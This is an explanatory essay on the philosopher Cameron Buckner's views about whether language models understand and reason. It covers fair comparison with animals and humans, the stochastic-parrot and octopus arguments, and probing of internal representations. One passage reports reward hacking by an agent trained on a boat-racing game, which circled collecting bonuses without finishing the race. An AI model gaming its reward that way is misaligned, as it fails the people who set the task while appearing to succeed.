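# Cameron Buckner on whether language models understand and reason

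## What is the dispute, and how did Buckner's position develop after ChatGPT?

Cameron Buckner is a philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Florida who works on animal cognition and artificial intelligence. Much of his recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models converse, write code and solve hard mathematical problems, but researchers who know them equally well disagree about whether any understanding or reasoning produces the results. Buckner thinks both popular answers, a flat no and an easy yes, are too hasty. He has argued this mostly in papers written with Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, which makes it harder to tell what Buckner himself believes.

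### How a language model is made

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, counting some more heavily than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training changes those weights. For a language model, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, training starts from an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, which software cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The network receives a run of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next:

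P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", the network might put the highest probability on "be". An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. To write text, the finished network picks a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and starts again from the longer sequence. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism updates the network's encoding of each token based on the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the network to link "it" to "class".

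This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, engineers train the model further on example requests with good replies, and then on human rankings of alternative replies, to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. The most advanced models go through another stage, which trains them to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

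The redescription fallacy, as Millière and Buckner call it, is to conclude that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. This conclusion overlooks post-training, and it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection shaped animals for reproductive success, but that explains little about how a raven finds its food.

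### The two poles, and Buckner's route to them

Deflationism is the view that a language model's abilities amount to memorising and recombining text, without understanding or reasoning. Its best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, though their criticism was more about meaning than rote memory. The opposite extreme is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental traits to a nonhuman on too little evidence. Fluent text encourages this because, until recently, only people produced it.

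Buckner came to this dispute from an older one about animal minds. According to his PhilPeople profile, he began in logic-based AI and moved to philosophy because classical models of reasoning seemed so unlike how humans and animals solve problems. In 2013 he published an article on Morgan's canon, the rule in comparative psychology that researchers should rule out simple explanations of an animal's behaviour before accepting sophisticated ones. In 2016 he and two biologists reported an experiment on whether ravens take account of what an unseen competitor can see. He turned to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, in a 2018 article that focused on networks that recognise images. In 2019 he argued that animals without language can still make practically rational inferences.

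Buckner's book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) defends a moderate empiricism. On this view, the mind starts without innate ideas but with general-purpose faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, that extract abstract knowledge from experience. Buckner recommends that engineers build AI the same way, from several cooperating network modules, and calls this programme the "DoGMA", for domain-general modular architecture.

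Buckner argues that memorisation cannot account for everything language models do, so deflationism fails as a general theory of them. He also holds that fluency does not establish a human-like mind, since a system can give right answers for the wrong reasons. In his view, words like "understanding" and "reasoning" cover many different things, so researchers should say which capacity they mean and then test for it, with controlled experiments on new material and interventions inside the network. They should interpret failures as carefully as successes, because an error may show that a model lacks an ability or only that something prevented the model from using it. Buckner adds that critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of human thought, a bias for which he coined the word "anthropofabulation".

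### The record before November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Buckner was interested in language models two years earlier. Buckner's curriculum vitae, dated 16 August (Buckner, 2024), lists a workshop on GPT-3 and human understanding that OpenAI and New York University ran together on 1 October 2020. GPT-3 was the first language model to become widely known. The entry gives an event and a date, so it is evidence only of interest.

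The first substantial text is Buckner (2021), *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. Buckner answers four common criticisms of deep networks, largely by pointing out that humans share the alleged faults. His examples are image classifiers and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. He leaves language out because, he says, evaluating systems like GPT-3 "deserves its own specialized article- (or book-)length treatment". He concedes that this "may seem an odd omission", since the same biases affect judgements about linguistic behaviour, including in the Turing test.

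In the same passage, he was cautious about language. He thought the most likely default was that humans are the only animals with a compositional recursive grammar, meaning rules that build phrases out of phrases and can apply again to their own output. He granted that GPT-3 and its relatives had performed impressively at translation, question answering and producing text. He left open whether any present or future network could implement such a grammar. He also left open whether networks can compose new representations on the fly, carry a strategy over to a very different task, and distinguish causes from correlations.

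The third item is a long podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022), which appeared on 26 July, four months before ChatGPT, while Buckner was finishing the book. The host asked whether language is a faculty of its own. Buckner replied that the book treats it as part of attention "just for narrative structure", but he also gave an argument for placing it there. He suggested that the grammatical abilities unique to humans may depend on something like a system of pointers, which keeps track of positions in a growing sentence structure so that the mind can process its parts in the right order. Such a system would be a sophisticated form of attention, perhaps combined with memory, and attention is also the central innovation of the transformer.

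This interview already contains both halves of Buckner's later position. He calls it "totally wrong" to treat deep learning as behaviourism reborn, with a few principles of association applied to huge data sets. He also says that generative networks can do some of the jobs that David Hume assigned to the imagination, but declines to say that anyone has built a system with "a real imagination". He sees the networks as partial models that may capture some of what makes imagination possible in a brain.

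### The record since

Buckner's book came out after ChatGPT, but he had nearly finished the manuscript by the summer of 2022, so it is weak evidence of how he reacted to ChatGPT. The opening chapter briefly mentions language models, using GPT-3 (175 billion adjustable parameters) and Google's PaLM (540 billion) to illustrate a radical form of empiricism, the view that general intelligence will arrive if engineers simply add data and computing power. Buckner rejects this view. He also says he will not argue that current networks have intelligence, cognition, rationality or consciousness. He calls them "at best, slivers of rational agents", without bodies, developmental histories or social lives.

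A footnote in the same chapter discusses "induction heads", components of a transformer that researchers at the AI company Anthropic analysed in 2022. When a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head copies the earlier sequence by raising the probability of B. The researchers found that the same components also work when the later item only resembles A in the network's internal encoding, and that they play a part in translation. Buckner takes this to suggest a deep mathematical similarity between literal copying and some of the most abstract things these networks do. If he is right, evidence that a model copies does not by itself show that it does nothing intelligent.

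The earliest items on Buckner's curriculum vitae after ChatGPT with titles focused on language models are two talks from June 2023. One, in Düsseldorf, was about "interventionist methods" for studying representations in language models. The other, in Bochum, was titled "Artificial consciousness worth studying in LLMs". A title is weak evidence of his position, and this one does not state that any model is conscious. Three years later, Millière and Buckner reported an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models probably are not conscious.

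The treatment of language that Buckner had thought necessary in 2021 appeared in January 2024, in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024). Millière and Buckner begin with "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up stored replies to every possible remark, and most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent however well it talked. Millière and Buckner propose to treat the worry that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis and to see whether evidence can refute it. They conclude that it can, because the models sometimes regurgitate their training text but also blend patterns from it into new outputs. In a footnote they trace this procedure to Morgan's canon and cite Buckner's work on animals, so here at least they took the method from that earlier field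 almost unchanged.

Four months later, in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) admitted that their argument so far had been mostly negative. They had argued that memorisation was not enough, but had not described the mechanisms involved. Test scores could not reveal those mechanisms, partly because test questions appear in the models' training data, and partly because a test that measures an ability in humans may measure something else in a network. So they turned to causal intervention, in which a researcher changes a model's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. The talk in Düsseldorf had covered the same theme a year earlier.

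In June 2024 the philosopher Carrie Figdor interviewed Buckner about the book. New Books Network's summary, *Cameron J. Buckner, "From Deep Learning to Rational Machines"*, still places him between the view that the mind starts as a blank slate and the view that it has innate faculties that each serve a single domain. The network wrote the summary, not Buckner, but nothing in it suggests that he had moved away from the book's programme.

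The latest full statement of Buckner's position is his survey with Millière, which the journal *Philosophy Compass* accepted in May 2026. They briefly reject the idea that a language model is literally a Blockhead, because models have a limited capacity to memorise and produce text found nowhere in their training data. They now give more room to a subtler sceptical view, that models cope with cases close to their training examples and fail on cases that are truly unlike them. Small changes in a question's wording can make performance collapse, which supports this view, but Millière and Buckner treat the matter as unsettled. They also think that whether models reason depends on what one means by "reason" and on evidence that is still in dispute.

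### Who speaks in the joint papers

Millière and Buckner wrote all three of these papers together, with Millière named first. The papers are partly surveys, which they call "opinionated", and describe positions that neither author necessarily holds. Where they write "we argue", the claim belongs to both, but other views in the papers may not be Buckner's. In the 2026 paper, for instance, they discuss how a state inside a language model could come to represent something in the world beyond text. The main discussion relies on a proposal by Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo that post-training selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. An endnote covers Buckner's own theory, on which a state is about whatever the system's error-correction tends to make it a better indicator of over time. They likewise present his 2019 account of inference without language as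 the most permissive of several options, without saying it is the right one.

Texts by Buckner alone would help, but there are few since the book. His 2024 curriculum vitae lists a chapter in preparation, "Inner speech for AIs", which picks up an idea from the 2022 interview, where he said he wanted to see a system that coordinates memory and mental imagery with an "internal monologue from a verbal transformer". It also lists a short book on generative AI with Millière, under contract for the Cambridge Elements series. Neither was on PhilPeople's list of his publications in June 2026, though such lists are often incomplete. That list does include a forthcoming chapter on interventionist methods for interpreting deep networks, but the curriculum vitae lists it under an earlier title as another joint work. The record for 2025 includes an invitation to lecture at a conference in A Coruña but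 no new text on language models.

### A change of mind?

After ChatGPT, Buckner shifted his focus from vision and games to language, which he had already identified in 2021 as the next topic to address. It is less clear whether his evidence also shifted from behaviour to internal mechanisms, and whether his opinions stayed the same.

Buckner was interested in mechanisms well before ChatGPT, and told Brain Inspired that he tends "to be a mechanist in these types of disputes". At that time he had in mind mechanisms that a network might share with a brain. His favourite case was the image-recognition network, whose alternating layers resemble the simple and complex cells of the primate visual system. In the joint papers, the purpose of looking inside a model is instead to find out whether its success on a task comes from the ability that the task is supposed to measure, which doesn't require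 comparing the model with a brain.

The question Buckner was asking also changed. In the book, he asks what neural networks can teach us about minds, and above all whether a mind could do without innate knowledge. He could pursue that while declining to say whether the networks had any mental properties. In their papers, he and Millière ask what the networks themselves can do. They return to the older question in the last section of the second part of the 2024 introduction, where they discuss using language models as models of human cognition, provided that researchers suitably constrain the models' design and training.

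Buckner's views have changed most clearly on grammar. In 2021 he left open whether a network could implement recursive grammar. In 2026 he and Millière hold that language models can become sensitive to the nested structure of sentences and to links between distant words, and that this is evidence against Noam Chomsky's old claim that statistical learning could never get that far. This falls short of full recursive competence, so it only partly answers the question Buckner had left open. He and Millière still regard the evidence on how far networks can build unfamiliar structures from familiar parts as contested. Nothing in the record looks like a reversal, since Buckner neither dismissed language models in 2021 nor defended them in 2024.

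Buckner also does not appear to have said that ChatGPT surprised him or changed his mind. The closest remark found is from July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when he spoke of the "sense of wonder" that many people felt at DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It could generate images of scenes that were almost certainly not in its training data, and he added that nobody yet fully understood how it did so.

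## How can a machine be compared fairly with a human?

Buckner takes his answer from comparative psychology, whose researchers have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities animals share with people. They learned that their own expectations could bias a comparison in favor of either the animal or the human. He thinks AI researchers are repeating some of the same mistakes and could borrow the remedies.

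### Three biases

Anthropocentrism, the opposite of anthropomorphism, credits animals with too little mental ability. Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, distinguishes three forms. A researcher may test animals only on tasks that suit humans, may find animals interesting only when they behave like us, or may define a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability satisfies it. Buckner cares most about the last form, which he calls semantic anthropocentrism. It is sometimes defensible, because some abilities may be unique to humans, but it is often a mistake. For example, someone might assume that only an animal that navigates by sight could have a mental map, though a bat might build one from echoes.

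Anthropofabulation combines semantic anthropocentrism with an exaggerated idea of how well humans think. People give careful reasons for things they did on a whim, remember events that never happened and overrate their own abilities. A researcher who judges machines by this exaggerated idea of human thinking will set a standard that most humans fail to meet most of the time.

Buckner's main example is the argument over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues said no, because chimpanzees had not shown that they could track what others see or know across very different situations. But Povinelli conceded that humans don't rely on such a general ability in most of their everyday dealings. Buckner writes "ms" for an internal state that tracks another's mental state with some unspecified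 reliability, "ms+" for one that does so as reliably as a typical human, and "ms++" for the best that humans can manage. A definition that requires ms+ might be defensible, but it is anthropofabulation to require ms++ and call anything less a fake.

The bias also hides flaws in experiments. The primatologist Christophe Boesch found studies in which experimenters tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but had strangers test chimpanzees from behind Plexiglas. An anthropomorphic observer would credit a chimpanzee with a human grasp of other minds after one clever response, while an anthropocentric one would accept only a response that looked like a child's. The anthropofabulist assumes that human social understanding works equally well anywhere, and so compares the two scores without considering the different testing conditions. Those conditions do seem to matter. Chimpanzees in a well-known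 1996 study failed a range of tasks, and in 2008 other chimpanzees passed some of the same ones. The later researchers suspected that their animals had more experience of working with people.

### Morgan's canon and Hume's dictum

C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of comparative psychology, proposed that researchers rule out simple explanations of behavior before accepting more complex ones. He meant this rule, now called Morgan's canon, to guard against anthropomorphism. Researchers follow it by designing tasks that animals could not solve by reflex or simple conditioning. Many psychologists take the canon to mean that when a result fits both a simple and a complex explanation, they should accept the simple one by default. Buckner prefers a weaker reading, on which such a result leaves the question open.

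The "Blockhead" null hypothesis that Buckner and Millière later used for language models is arguably closer to the strong reading, since a null hypothesis stands until someone refutes it.

The canon does not help if researchers have defined the ability too demandingly. To address this, Buckner draws on David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that any hypothesis about a mental operation common to "men and beasts" must apply to both. Hume complained that philosophers kept explaining thought by subtleties beyond the reach of animals, and even of children and ordinary people. Buckner concludes that researchers should define abilities by criteria they can apply fairly to both sides, set at the level of typical adults and children. They should also be as sceptical of the human evidence as of the animal evidence, including what people say about their own thinking, which may mislead. This approach does not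 assume that animals have the ability, and anyone who wants to study exceptional human performance can coin a separate term for it.

Buckner wants both rules because they apply at different stages. Hume's dictum governs what to test for, and Morgan's canon governs what to conclude from the results. A researcher who followed only the canon could interpret the results of an unfair test rigorously, while one who followed only the dictum would test the machine fairly but might conclude too easily that it had the ability in question.

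Buckner admits a weakness in the dictum. If the standard is what children can do, someone has to choose the children's age, and almost any animal would pass at six months while none would at twenty years. He gives no general answer, but suggests using children too young to have had a kind of upbringing that researchers could not reproduce for the animal. It is hard to see how this would work for a language model, whose training resembles no stage of childhood.

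### Competence and performance

Both rules rely on a distinction between what a system can do and what it does on a test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Inferring competence from a score can go wrong in both directions, since a student may do well by cheating or may have the competence but panic and do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers almost always apply the distinction to successes and hardly ever to failures.

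In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, and can fail for reasons unrelated to that ability. Even a model that has never seen the test questions can succeed because some superficial cue happens to go with the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe several reasons for the unrelated failures. The test may demand some extra skill, or the model may need more computation than the tester allows. For example, it may fail when it must answer at once but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. One process inside the network may also interfere with another. Small networks that have learned a general method for a type of addition can still get sums wrong because memorised answers interfere with it.

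Because "ideal conditions" can be defined loosely, someone who wants to defend a model can blame every failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to check such a claim is to look inside the model and see whether the supposed obstacle caused the failure.

Buckner also worried in 2021 that a disagreement about what matters can pass for a disagreement about facts, because people can define a competence in different ways. He advises suspicion whenever a critic says that a system lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, since these words are honorifics and the critic can change what they require at will. His example is a paper by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who denied that deep networks really learn. They reserved the term for agents that can demonstrate what they have learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student might, which would mean that children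 don't really learn to walk or talk.

### Four complaints about deep networks

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* applies all this to four popular arguments that deep networks are fundamentally unlike human minds. Buckner aims only to show that these arguments don't establish the difference. He says he is not trying to prove that networks are intelligent, or even deeply similar to us. The arguments vary considerably in strength.

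Critics say that networks need far too much data. ImageNet, the standard training set for image recognition, has 14 million labelled pictures. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on some 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 or 7,000 views of it, and the brain replays and recombines experiences during sleep. He puts the fair total in the tens of thousands. People can also learn a new handwritten character from a single example, but only after years of practice with other characters, which laboratories don't record. This reply is good for vision but much weaker for Go, because Lee would have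 had to replay every game of his life two thousand times to match AlphaGo's total.

Adversarial images, which people construct to fool a network, raise a different problem. One network famously labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change to the pixels too slight for humans to notice. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as objects. When people had to choose from a list of labels, they could guess the network's choice with high accuracy. A person can see that an inkblot looks like a duck without thinking it is one, but the networks had no "none of these" option.

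That explains the meaningless patterns but not the panda, since nobody sees a gibbon there. Buckner relies on Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that they could classify ordinary photographs. When the same researchers removed the features that made networks vulnerable, accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped. The networks seem to detect patterns that help predict what is in a picture but that humans miss. This makes "gibbon" look less like a stupid mistake, but it also partly supports the critics, because it means that the network and the human use different features.

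Buckner discusses the complaint that networks are opaque, meaning that nobody can tell why a network decided as it did. He separates what caused a decision from what would justify it. People assume that their own explanations cover both. In "choice blindness" experiments, subjects pick an option, the experimenter distracts them and hands them a different one, and most of them readily explain why they chose it. Buckner also discusses a technique that generates the image to which a given unit in a network responds most strongly. It produced chimeras such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which made the networks look alien, but researchers got equally strange pictures when they applied the technique to neurons in a live monkey. He allows that we may have good reasons to demand more openness from machines than from people.

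The last complaint is reward hacking, where a network finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. OpenAI trained a network on a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in tight circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. In reply, Buckner points to players of *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues for small amounts of experience. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, and designers fix the problem by changing the rewards. I find this the weakest of the replies, because a player who farms statues can presumably also play the game properly, but nothing in the boat example suggests that the network could have finished the race.

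### A fair test for language models

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank ran the kind of test that Buckner's method calls for. Developmental psychologists have long known that a child may fail a task because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank asked whether such "task demands" hurt weaker models most, as they do younger children.

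They tested 13 open base models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and measured each ability by a more demanding and a less demanding method. For grammar, the demanding method was to show the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and ask which was more correct. The less demanding method asked nothing. Hu and Frank simply checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They tested word prediction in a similar way. For number puzzles based on analogy, and for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, they compared the model's own written answers with its preference among fixed options. For the tasks that they scored right or wrong, they measured the gap between the methods in log odds, where p is the share of correct answers:

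demand gap = log[p(easy) / (1 − p(easy))] − log[p(hard) / (1 − p(hard))]

"Easy" and "hard" here describe the method of asking; the underlying problem stays the same. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The change in the gap with size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for the trick questions, where larger models often preferred the tempting answer. The Pythia family of models showed little change with size. Hu and Frank also followed a single model through its training and found that the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

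A small model can fail a grammar quiz and still be sensitive to grammar. Whether the quiz was unfair depends on which competence one wants to measure, since answering questions about sentences is also a skill. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. If the gap they found keeps shrinking as models grow, task demands should be a poor excuse for failures by the much larger models of 2026.

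Millière and Buckner cite this case briefly in an endnote to support the claim that failure need not mean incompetence. When they discuss grammar in the main text, their evidence also comes from measured probabilities, not from prompting models to judge sentences.

Andrew Lampinen's re-test, which Millière and Rathkopf describe, is closer to the case of the caregiver's lap than this experiment, which had no human participants. An earlier study had found that humans beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. But the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. Scoring can also favor humans. Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that linguists may expect near-perfect accuracy from a network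 before they grant it human-like grammar, while they dismiss human slips as performance errors.

### Problems with the method

The reply about data hunger does not carry over well to language. A child may get thousands of views of a toy in ten minutes, but hears only about 1,500 words in ten minutes of ordinary talk. Millière and Buckner grant that language models are trained on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears, and conclude that the models do not directly refute the argument that children need innate knowledge to learn grammar.

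A better reply is to train models on less data. In 2024 Millière and Buckner pointed to the BabyLM challenge, whose entrants trained models on a small collection of text that included children's books and speech addressed to children. On a standard test of syntax, the winners beat models trained on trillions of words. Millière and Buckner called these results tentative, and the results concern grammar, not the wider abilities of a chatbot. The amount of training data is good evidence about whether a model learns as a child does, but much weaker evidence about what the model can do once it has learned.

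The reply that humans fail too has limits. If competent humans often make a certain mistake, the mistake is poor evidence that a machine lacks the competence, but it does not follow that the machine has it. Two systems can fail the same test for unrelated reasons, as the boat and the statue-builders may have done. The evidence for a similarity is better when humans and models find the same items hard, as happens in some logic tasks, but even then the causes could differ. This objection does not undermine Buckner's stated aim in 2021, which was only to remove bad arguments for a difference. Using his replies as proof of human-like thought goes beyond that aim.

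Humans sometimes succeed where models fail. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critic's published comments from a 2024 panel on Buckner's book, discusses systems that link words to pictures. The book treats these systems as impressive evidence that networks can combine familiar ideas in new ways. In one study, the model CLIP handled phrases like "red cube" more than 92% of the time, but got none of the new cases right when it had to tell "cube behind cylinder" from the reverse. In another, people answered questions about multi-panel images perfectly, while the best model managed about 72%. These systems are old, so we can infer little about current ones from the scores, but the critic's other point is less dated. Researchers may be able to fix such failures by adjusting the training data, but if they want to explain human imagination, the data should resemble what humans experience.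 Buckner accepts this constraint in his book.

Another, more basic objection is that human thought is the only clear case of thinking in language and so must be the standard. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human thought is a sensible place to start but should not become a requirement. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by an unfamiliar method. In their view, a network with its own general method for adding numbers can add, while one that looks up memorised sums cannot. They distinguish mechanistic chauvinism from anthropofabulation because it concerns how a system works, not how well humans perform.

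In their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Bruce Rushing and Daniel Herrmann (2025) praise Buckner's case that sceptics overrate human performance, and his command of the relevant science. They are more critical of the theory this case supports, the DoGMA, which is his proposal that a mind needs several general-purpose faculties. They argue that he never states it precisely enough for researchers to derive predictions from it and test them.

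## Do language models understand what they say?

A fair test needs a definition of the ability it measures, and people who disagree about whether language models understand often have different abilities in mind. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first looks up the time in a table of past observations and scores 83% on a test. The second computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and scores 76%. Anyone who equates understanding with performance should say the first program understands falling objects better, while anyone who thinks understanding depends on what happens inside a system will probably choose the second, because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

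Buckner is closer to the second view, but he tends to avoid the word "understanding". In 2024 Millière and Buckner replaced it with "semantic competence", which they divided into inferential and referential competence. Inferential competence covers relations between words, as in defining, paraphrasing and translating. Referential competence connects words to things, as when someone recognises a chair or fetches a hammer on request. They credited language models with a good deal of inferential competence, but said it was more controversial whether the models have referential competence.

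### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller treat meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents behind them. On their view, to understand an expression is to work out the speaker's intent, which is about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A language model's training data contain only form, the written marks themselves. Bender and Koller claim that form alone does not carry enough information to recover the relation between expressions and intents. They conclude that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

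Bender and Koller's argument depends mostly on the claim that form is not enough, which they support with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send the kind of praise that B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because it cannot connect the words to sticks or bears. GPT-2, a 2019 model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

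The bear problem also requires ingenuity, so Bender and Koller add two plainer cases. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what the programs do, is asked to run one. In the other, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, but they think the unfairness supports their point, since the training data leave out what the model would need.

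Bender, Gebru and colleagues explained why people are fooled in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Readers automatically imagine a writer's beliefs and intentions, so they find coherent meaning in fluent text whether or not anyone meant anything by it. They called a language model a stochastic (probabilistic) parrot because, in their account, it strings together linguistic forms according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

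Millière and Buckner note that the core concern is meaning, so a model could write a new sentence and still be a parrot in this sense. Their own 2024 paper had described the parrot as regurgitating strings it did not understand. In a footnote, they also defended real parrots, which can learn abstract concepts and apply them rationally.

More recently, Bender has put more emphasis on conversation as a joint activity. In the April 2025 lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender repeats the octopus argument but also says that "the meaning is not in the text". Listeners combine the words with common sense and guesses about the speaker's purposes, and Bender says that nobody designs machines to make meaning jointly with people. Adding pictures to the training data would not answer this objection.

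### How far the argument reaches

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is narrower than its reputation, because it applies only to systems that learn purely by predicting strings. They allow that photographs, records of interaction or labelled relations between texts could supply some meaning. They also concede that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, though they say a developer would have to equip the model to interpret them. Current chatbots are not the systems they described, since they are post-trained on human judgements and have often been trained on images. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. This does not refute the octopus argument, because the tests are short and the models have learned from more than raw text.

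People commit the redescription fallacy when they infer from a model's training goal that it can only predict tokens. They ignore post-training and treat the training goal as a full description of the model. In 2024 Millière and Buckner described a broader version of the fallacy that also covered dismissals of language models as mere statistics or linear algebra. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. People who argue this way need separate evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability in question.

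This answers the claim that a chatbot is "just" predicting the next word, but not Bender and Koller, who try to supply the missing evidence with an argument about what the training data contain. Millière and Buckner agree that a model's data and training goal plausibly limit what it can represent, but their point about post-training applies to anyone who extends Bender and Koller's 2020 conclusion to ChatGPT.

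Bender and Koller consider whether the octopus could keep replying sensibly without learning meaning if it saw enough messages. They answer that people always have new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that anything that doesn't grasp meaning must work like Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

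Language models do memorise, but they could not hold a conversation by memory alone. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which deep networks learned randomly assigned labels for huge numbers of examples, where there was no pattern to find. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, and the models they surveyed had between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² adjustable parameters. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to store with a reply to each. Since models respond sensibly to new remarks, they must compute their replies from something more general than a list. It remains open whether what they use amounts to meaning, or only lets them handle cases close to their training examples.

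### How words might refer

Stevan Harnad set out an older version of this worry, the "grounding problem", in 1990. Nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Millière and Buckner survey two main replies defending language models.

One reply is that language models inherit reference from us. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a name refers through a chain of use that leads back to the original naming, so people can refer to someone about whom they know almost nothing. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. The training text comes from people whose words already refer, so a model's words may refer too, provided that the model counts as part of the linguistic community. The main difficulty is that Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did, and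 it is unclear whether a language model can intend this. Steffen Koch argues that the model's design, which makes it continue past patterns of use, can replace this intention. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. Neither proposal easily explains how a model can coin a name, for instance for part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters, since no earlier use gives that name a reference.

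The other reply is that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a web of other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is no clear object to point at. Text is full of evidence about how concepts relate, so a model could learn their roles without contact with the world. There is some evidence for this, since even in simple early networks the distances between word encodings correlated with people's ratings of how concepts are related. But statistical associations may not be the inferential relations that the theory requires. Block, who developed a version of this theory in 1986, also wanted the roles to connect perception with action, and a text-only model doesn't perceive or act in any straightforward sense.

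Millière and Buckner report both replies without adopting either. They themselves say that the dispute depends on one's theory of what gives words meaning, and that the training text "arguably" gives models an indirect causal link to the world, but they do not think such a link is enough. In 2024 they warned against making it too easy to count as a member of a linguistic community, and said that a model might inherit a link to human usage and still lack meaning of its own.

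### A test for representation

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states instead of its words. According to Millière and Buckner, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. The last condition needs explaining, because a state that represented whatever triggered it could never be wrong. If a frog's neural state responded to flies and occasionally to bees, it would represent "fly or bee" and be correct in both cases.

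Their worked example comes from grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. To find out whether a model represents the subject as singular or plural, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. They record the model's activations, the numbers that its units produce, as it reads sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the activations, and check it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the information is there.
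2. They erase the information about number and leave the rest of the activations intact. If a model that used to choose the right verbs now gets agreement wrong, it was relying on that information. Karim Lasri and colleagues found this effect in 2022.
3. They take a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly chose a plural verb. If the probe reads the activations as "plural", they shift them towards "singular". If the model then chooses a singular verb, the original mistake probably came from a state that was wrong about the subject.

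Decoding information from a language model does little to prove that the model represents it. Millière and Buckner compare such decoding to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might be possible with good enough equipment, but the pond would not represent the word.

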